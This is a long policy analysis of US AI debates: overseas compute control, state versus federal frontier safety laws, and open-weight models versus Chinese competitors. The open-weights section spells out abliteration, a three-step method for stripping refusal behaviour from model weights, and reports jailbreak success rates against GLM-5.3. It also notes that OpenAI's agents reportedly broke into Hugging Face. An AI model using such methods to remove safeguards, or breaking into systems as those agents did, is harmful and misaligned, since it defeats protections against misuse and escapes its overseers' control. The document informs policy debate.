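If a model running at Stargate UAE started attacking computer networks and Washington wanted the whole cluster off within a day, OpenAI could probably stop its own models remotely, provided its connection still worked. But the chips, the power supply and the armed guards would all be in the UAE. If the Emirati government refused to switch the cluster off, it could run open-weight models on the chips without asking any American company.

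Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that data centres must be "secured as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was talking about protecting them, not seizing them, but a government that regards data centres as national assets may not let Washington decide when they run.

Washington has more power over a longer period, because it can withhold new chips, and a cluster that never gets any will fall behind within a few years. This is a serious threat to a government planning for 2030, but it carries little weight in an immediate decision. The threat may also weaken with time. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who favours the partnership, told EnterpriseAM that he expects growing Gulf autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep".

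Hawks who favour the sales compare an American-equipped cluster in Abu Dhabi with a Chinese-equipped one, and they are right that Washington would have more control over the American-equipped cluster. Their critics compare that cluster with the same chips in Texas, where American courts and police could enforce an order to shut down. The hawks' comparison is fairer when the buyer could get a similar cluster from Huawei, but buyers currently can't get one for large-scale training.

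Iranian attacks might also decide whether the chip sales strengthen America. Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in an April 2026 video, and the site is near an air base that hosts American troops. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its damaged Emirati zones. Hawks who count Gulf data centres towards American strength have to allow for losing them in the kind of war where they would be most useful.

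The public knows little about the security terms. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the 2025 approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS said it would monitor. The July 2026 rule is more specific. Licence-free chips can go only to approved recipients and users, and approval does not override BIS's bans on certain uses. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help prevent smuggling. The rule does not give Washington a right to shut down the chips or take them back, though unpublished agreements might.

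Democrats are likely to ask about those terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, attacked the July rule because it also promised favourable treatment for MGX. The fund had used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The licence-free status of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. BIS has not explained what becoming American would involve.

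## Federal preemption of state AI safety laws

In the United States, the binding safety rules for companies that train frontier models come from state legislatures. Accelerationists want Congress to preempt those rules, partly because they think the rules help China. Most safety advocates oppose preemption unless it comes with a strong federal law. China hawks are divided, and some of the most effective opponents of preemption have been Republicans.

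### The state laws

Three states have passed safety laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who warn about such risks, and these larger companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

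New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts similar duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the safety-report bill that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, two members of Congress published a federal alternative only weeks later, in June 2026.

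California's and New York's AI safety laws mostly require a company to write down its precautions, follow them and report what goes wrong. The company does not have to ask the state's permission before it trains or releases a model.

Preemption could reach much further than these three laws, because states also regulate deepfakes, children's chatbots, hiring software and other uses of AI. Its reach depends on the wording of each federal proposal, since "preemption" can mean blocking every state AI law or only rules about catastrophic risk.

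### The China argument for preemption

The claim that preemption would help the United States against China builds on the wider argument that the country must not slow down. It goes like this:

1. Many states are writing AI rules, and these burden American developers.
2. The burden slows developers enough to help China catch up.
3. One national rule would cost less than many state rules.
4. Congress should therefore replace the state rules with a national one.

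Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said in March 2026 that companies could not have a framework for 50 different states "and really survive", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the centre-left industry group Chamber of Progress, also wants regulation to be mostly federal. He complains that Washington takes the race with China less seriously than Beijing does.

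States are writing many AI rules, but only three have frontier safety laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills of every kind in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The frontier safety laws also cover very few companies. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

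Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association, says inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That sounds like a real problem, but SB 53 doesn't create it, because the law's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue exclude small businesses.

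The frontier laws also seem unlikely to slow any developer much. If a developer hired 20 people at $400,000 each solely to comply with them, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a risk plan, and a much smaller share for the largest. The headcount and salary are invented, but the real cost would have to be many times higher to change the race with China. Reporting does not have to delay the next training run either.

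*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the states disagree about definitions and about which companies to cover. But some differences are easy to handle. For example, a developer can meet both California's and New York's ordinary deadlines by sending every incident report to both states within 72 hours.

The White House's response to a Utah bill suggests that it objects to more than inconsistency among state laws. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law, along with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It went beyond California's law in some ways, such as by requiring child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill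 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate. If the White House objected only to differences among state laws, a bill so close to California's should have been one of the easier ones to fix.

Accelerationists have a better argument about laws that states might pass later. A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can decide how the company trains it. If California required a licence for each large training run, it would slow developers everywhere. Kovacevich already sees a "creep of blue state laws" amounting to a muddled national standard. The complaint is fair on democratic grounds, since Texans did not elect the legislators who wrote SB 53. But it conflicts with the claim that developers must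 follow fifty rulebooks, because a company that follows the strictest state's rules would mostly comply with the other states' rules too.

Whether a national rule would cost less than state laws depends on what it requires. The trade association's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Even if those assumptions are right, they concern how fast businesses adopt AI, not how fast frontier developers train models. A national rule could easily cost frontier developers more than the state laws do. The leading federal bill would require the largest developers to undergo regular outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

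### Preemption without a federal standard

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill, without offering federal safety rules in return. Opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

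Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to a bill, this time the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the provision "was not going to get in", and it was left out. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that Lieu considered a patchwork of state laws inefficient and did not oppose preemption itself, but he wanted a reasonable federal standard first and said that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing".

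Eight days later Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365 relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

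The administration then asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

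The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before a judge could rule. Federal pressure may therefore work even where its legal basis is doubtful, though Colorado's governor had reservations about the original law from the day he signed it.

### How hawks voted and what they said

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The majority included Jim Banks, Pete Ricketts and Elizabeth Warren, who all sponsor or champion chip controls, as well as Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz. Cruz had been the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate and voted to remove it only once he had clearly lost. The vote shows how toxic the proposal had become, but it is a poor guide to what each senator believed.

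Two China hawks, Hawley and Steve Bannon, publicly opposed the moratorium before the vote. Both are populists who do not think freeing large technology companies from state law would be a victory over China.

Blackburn killed the moratorium, but in March 2026 she published her own draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, which would override at least some state AI laws while leaving states some power to protect consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. These positions are consistent if she opposed the moratorium because it put nothing in place of the state laws.

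House Republican leaders are more supportive of preemption. Steve Scalise of Louisiana has supported broad bans on state AI regulation. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on developing AI would make the United States "lose our edge to China". He was arguing against a national halt, not state laws, but he also told frontier developers to regulate themselves, which leaves little room for either.

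Conservatives outside Congress have also defended the states. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding technology companies to account while Congress did nothing. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, beat a sitting Republican in the June 2026 primary for the Utah Senate with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. The White House's opposition evidently did not stop him from winning, but one primary is weak evidence about Republican voters in general.

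Some Republicans cite foreign rivals as a reason for federal safety rules. Erin Houchin of Indiana, who co-sponsored the main federal bill, said the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Her view is compatible with preemption, but it conflicts with the idea that any rule helps China.

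### The proposed bargain

After the moratorium failed, Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, proposed a trade in which Congress would preempt state AI laws and impose safety rules on frontier developers. Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, endorsed the idea and tried to persuade both sides to accept it.

A trade seemed possible because the two sides care most about different laws. Accelerationists worry about hundreds of state bills on every use of AI, while safety advocates worry mainly about a handful of companies. Many advocates would trade a state law on hiring software for federal audits of the most dangerous models.

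Accelerationists hesitated to compromise because the White House already supported them. According to Leicht, some wondered why they should compromise when they had all the leverage. They also had Leading the Future, a political action committee with $100 million that was rumoured to be planning to target politicians aligned with AI safety.

Leicht thought the accelerationists around Trump, whom he called the "tech right", were overestimating their position. They brought the president money and expertise but hardly any voters. That was enough to win on issues the public ignored, as the cryptocurrency industry had done with similar spending. But voters were starting to care about AI because of jobs, children and electricity bills. He expected the most serious threat to come from populists inside the Republican Party. Attacking safety advocates carried little political risk, since they had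 no faction of Republican senators on their side, but in his view it wasted resources on the wrong opponent.

Safety advocates also hesitated, because they thought the tech right might soon lose power and they didn't trust people who had spent months attacking them. Leicht warned that populists who understood the technology less well would probably replace the tech right, and that an all-out fight could push the development work most relevant to safety into secrecy.

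Chip exports made the trade harder. Many safety advocates blamed the tech right for letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip less powerful than its best ones, and hoped new officials would restore the ban. Leicht argued, with some uncertainty, that the ban might not come back because Nvidia could by then influence the president directly. Later events support him. Months after David Sacks had left his post as AI adviser, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, according to Lau and colleagues.

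### From a ceiling to a floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a similar bargain in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill published on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them.

In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction. Licensed auditors with full access to records and staff would have checked compliance every six months, and developers could have faced penalties of up to $1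 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

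Safety groups liked the draft's audits but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect at least as much as it preempts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but argues that its preemption is so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze because they expected technology companies to use it in court against many other kinds of state law.

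Supporters could reasonably answer that the federal rules were stronger than California's when they were written. Critics worried that if a new danger appeared in 2028, states would be unable to respond and Congress might not act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on 1 December. He is willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, provided states keep their authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

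The sponsors rewrote the frontier part of the draft in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, and protections for minors. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge the order in court, but violating it could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

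Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of responses published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". ARI was less enthusiastic, and its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) asked for changes.

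The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of AI companies, welcomed the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal replacement needs a new office, written rules and licensed auditors, which take time to set up. The delay matters more than usual now because the Commerce Department would do most of the work under a president who opposes binding AI rules.

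On 19 November 2026, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a revised outline of the bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

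Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while one state gives them 3 days and another gives them 30. A federal ceiling would displace both state deadlines, while a floor would displace only the 30-day one. The comparison is harder when a state requires faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, and a court would probably have to decide which law protects people more.

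A federal floor gives accelerationists very little. Developers would take on new federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law, so the patchwork that accelerationists complain about would remain. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress should match the strongest protections that states have already passed. If it did, states would have less reason to add their own, and companies might get something close to one national standard, though a demanding one.

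Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that overriding Trump's veto would be much harder unless Congress weakened the bill. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

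Leicht had warned safety advocates against relying entirely on the midterms. Those who waited for them anyway now have a better offer from Congress than the one they turned down, but no federal law. They can wait longer than accelerationists can, because if Congress and Trump deadlock, California's SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect on January 1.

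## American open-weight models as an answer to China

In November 2026, two House committee chairmen proposed that the federal government help American developers publish open-weight models, so that American companies would stop building on Chinese ones. One was John Moolenaar, who wants to keep America's best chips out of China. Many safety advocates think publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model is one of the riskiest things a developer can do, wherever the developer is based.

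### What releasing weights does

Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can block some requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer loses these controls over those copies.

An open-weight model may still refuse to help with a cyberattack, because developers train their models to refuse. But the refusals come from the weights, which users can change. One method is to train the model a little more on examples in which it complies. Another, known as abliteration, hardly needs any training:

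1. Give the model many harmful requests that it refuses and many harmless ones that it answers. Record its activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes while working out a reply.
2. Subtract the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, r, that roughly separates refusing from complying.
3. Alter the weights to remove that direction, so that each activation x becomes x − (x·r)r. The model then has trouble refusing, but most of its other abilities survive.

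Anthropic used abliteration on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released in August 2026. The altered model refused less and still performed most normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the chairmen's report, puts the estimated cost of cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent at $4,400. If somebody uploads the altered version, others can use it without paying that cost.

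A developer also cannot recall a release. If it discovers six months later that its model can help make a weapon, it can publish a safer version, but every copy of the old one will still work.

The same features make open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anybody, and a company can adapt a model to its own work without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face's security team needed AI to analyse the attack. The commercial American services they tried blocked the work, because the team had to submit the attackers' commands and the safety controls could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own servers. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026)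 cites this incident to argue for giving defenders better access to American models. Ondrejka works for a company that sells AI software to military commands and acknowledges that the company would benefit.

### How the hawk position moved

Before 2025, some hawks wanted the government to have the power to restrict open models. In May 2024 Moolenaar, Michael McCaul and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to control exports of AI models. Publishing weights online makes them available abroad, so the department might have used that authority to restrict open releases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it did not become law.

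After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, criticising Meta's weak protections and warning that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment.

A bipartisan House task force on AI had already supported open models in December 2024, according to From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, written by an advocacy group that wanted that result.

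The following month, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, this was the first time a Chinese developer had seemingly innovated ahead of most American companies, which had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's breakthrough in such models. R1 weakened the case for restricting American releases, because people who could not get an American open model could now download a good Chinese one. It also led hawks to start worrying that the rest of the world would build on Chinese AI.

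Some hawks responded to DeepSeek's R1 by seeking to restrict dealings with China rather than by promoting American models. Nine days after R1 came out, Hawley introduced his bill to cut AI ties with China. Moolenaar's committee published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025, and HSToday lists its two main recommendations as strengthening export controls and preparing for strategic surprise. Three months later, the AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" and described them as having "geostrategic value", MeriTalk reported. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models.

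By the summer of 2026, the idea had support in both parties. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough to lead the AI race, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to identify barriers to using American open models and to publish assessments of rival models from hostile countries, according to Rep. Gabe Evans's office.

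The power that the ENFORCE Act sought might have achieved little anyway. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, the lawyer Joe Khawam thinks that export controls can reduce the risks of open models at a few points, such as the supply of computing power, but that controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

### The complaint about distillation

Many hawks believe Chinese open models are good partly because their developers copied American ones through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill without copying its weights.

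On 21 July 2026, days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Every AI developer uses distillation, often on its own models, and any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

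Companies that favour open models make a similar distinction. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by Amazon, AMD, Andreessen Horowitz and many others, asks for targeted legal remedies against unlawful extraction but opposes sweeping restrictions on the techniques.

Safety advocates have their own reason to oppose covert distillation, because it can move dangerous skills from a model whose developer can block misuse into one whose weights anyone can alter. Stopping it is therefore another policy the two camps share. But American open-weight models would make the copying easier. Chinese developers could download those models and train on their answers without fake accounts, or build directly on the American weights. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models.

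### The House investigation

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened their joint investigation in April 2026. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, then to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies and academics. On 20 November the two committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with five findings, 12 recommendations and a classified annex.

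Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

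Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Of the three cases, this one best supports the chairmen's complaint that buyers often cannot tell where an AI product comes from.

The committees called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases cannot show how common Chinese models are. For that, the report relies partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens (units of text) in American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could drastically understate the use of Chinese models, because they miss companies that run the models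 on their own servers. But the figures also miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could instead overstate it. Chinese models also made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. The best American open model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

Price explains much of this. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The difference per completed task may be smaller. If the Chinese model needs three times as many tokens, the American one costs only 10 times as much. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes a 2025 government test in which a small OpenAI model cost about 35 per cent less in total than DeepSeek's. Chinese models have since improved, though, and the savings can be large. Lindy,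 a San Francisco start-up that was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek and says it saved millions of dollars, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

The chairmen's evidence of harm is weaker. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the investigation did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. The investigation's report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems. Uren calls that warning "a bit handwavy" because it could be true of any AI model.

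### The warning about Zhipu

The report's claims about cyberattacks are better supported. Its main example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic tested in September. In ExploitBench's tests on Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, even without changing its weights.

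Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other testers reached similar conclusions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

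The chairmen also point to South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### The recommendations and their safety conditions

The first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", proposes a national initiative to give qualified American developers public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Federal agencies would buy the resulting models, giving developers a dependable customer. The government could also run a prize competition like those of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

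Training on frontier models would amount to legal domestic distillation. Uren, who likes the proposal, expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. A safety advocate might hate it too, because it would transfer skills from closed models to open ones, just as Moonshot's alleged copying did.

Other recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government use. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product. An independent board would investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents. The chairmen also want tougher action against illicit distillation and scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. None of these proposals has become law, and both men will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over in January.

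The safety conditions on the American initiative appear weak. It includes shared evaluation facilities, but *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Uren, Yeni Şafak and Smalley, 2026) does not mention a capability level above which developers should keep weights private, or a test that models must pass before release. Evaluation facilities can help a careful developer decide not to publish a model, but without such a rule, a careless developer could use them and publish anyway.

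### Influence without control

The case for American open weights has three premises:

- People who build on a country's models give that country influence.
- Good American open models would displace Chinese ones.
- Publishing them would add little danger, because comparable Chinese weights are already public.

The chairmen support the claim about influence by comparing Chinese AI to Huawei. Small American carriers bought Huawei's cheap network equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, announced the AI report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Howard Lutnick also used the word "addicted" to describe what American chips would do to Chinese developers.

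The comparison with Huawei only partly works. Downloaded weights keep working whatever Beijing decides, and running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees acknowledge. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once, which no carrier could have done with its Huawei equipment. Users depend on China mainly for future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

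American open weights would give Washington similarly loose influence. Axios quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicting that many countries would lean towards Chinese open models after Washington put temporary export controls on Anthropic's newest models. An American open model might win those countries back because Washington could not take it away. A hawk may think that worthwhile. A safety advocate would point out that the United States would gain popularity by giving up its ability to stop misuse, and could not get that ability back if the model turned out to be dangerous.

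### Whether American models would displace Chinese ones

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. None of these criteria depends on a model being Chinese, so a cheap American open model of the same quality would probably win many American customers.

Money is the main obstacle. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab already publish American open models, but Uren judges them worse than the Chinese ones. Leading Chinese developers are losing heavily, but state investment funds and subsidised computing power support them. An American company that spends billions training a model has little reason to give it away, so the House initiative relies on public computing power and federal purchases.

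The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using an antitrust exemption to encourage AI companies to release open-weight models. The companies want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Under the proposal, they would receive it if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

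Even a successful American model would mostly displace Chinese models in legitimate businesses. Criminals could still download GLM-5.3 and would choose whichever model worked best. The initiative might therefore reduce American companies' dependence on China without reducing misuse.

American open-weight models would also have to keep up with Chinese ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If the gap is similar for other skills and American developers published only models a year behind their best, those models would be worse than the Chinese ones and few companies would switch to them. A safety delay long enough to learn much about a model could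 make it useless for competing with China.

### How much danger another release adds

The hawks' best answer to safety advocates is that Chinese weights are already public. If an attacker is more likely to succeed with a new American model than with the best model already available, the release raises the attacker's chance of success by the difference. Otherwise the release doesn't raise it, because the attacker can keep using the old model.

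On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in about 14 per cent. By this measure, publishing the weights of Mythos Preview today would add less than two percentage points to the success rate already available from open-weight models, though keeping them private in April was reasonable. Publishing a newer model could add far more. In Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 simulated attacks and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, though the tests were not identical. The hawks' answer could therefore justify releasing a model like last spring's best American one, but not the current best.

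The comparison also has to cover each danger separately. A Chinese model that attacks software as well as an American one may contain much less knowledge about how to make a biological virus more contagious, and ExploitBench would not show the difference.

Small risks can also add up over many releases. Suppose American and Chinese developers take turns publishing models, each 5 per cent more capable than the last. No single release adds much danger, and each developer can say that a nearly equal model was already public. But after 10 releases, the best open model is 63 per cent more capable. China hawks can reply that Chinese developers would have reached that level alone. Perhaps they would, but they could now learn from American weights. Beijing may also restrict its best models, which would leave American developers as the ones making dangerous abilities freely available.

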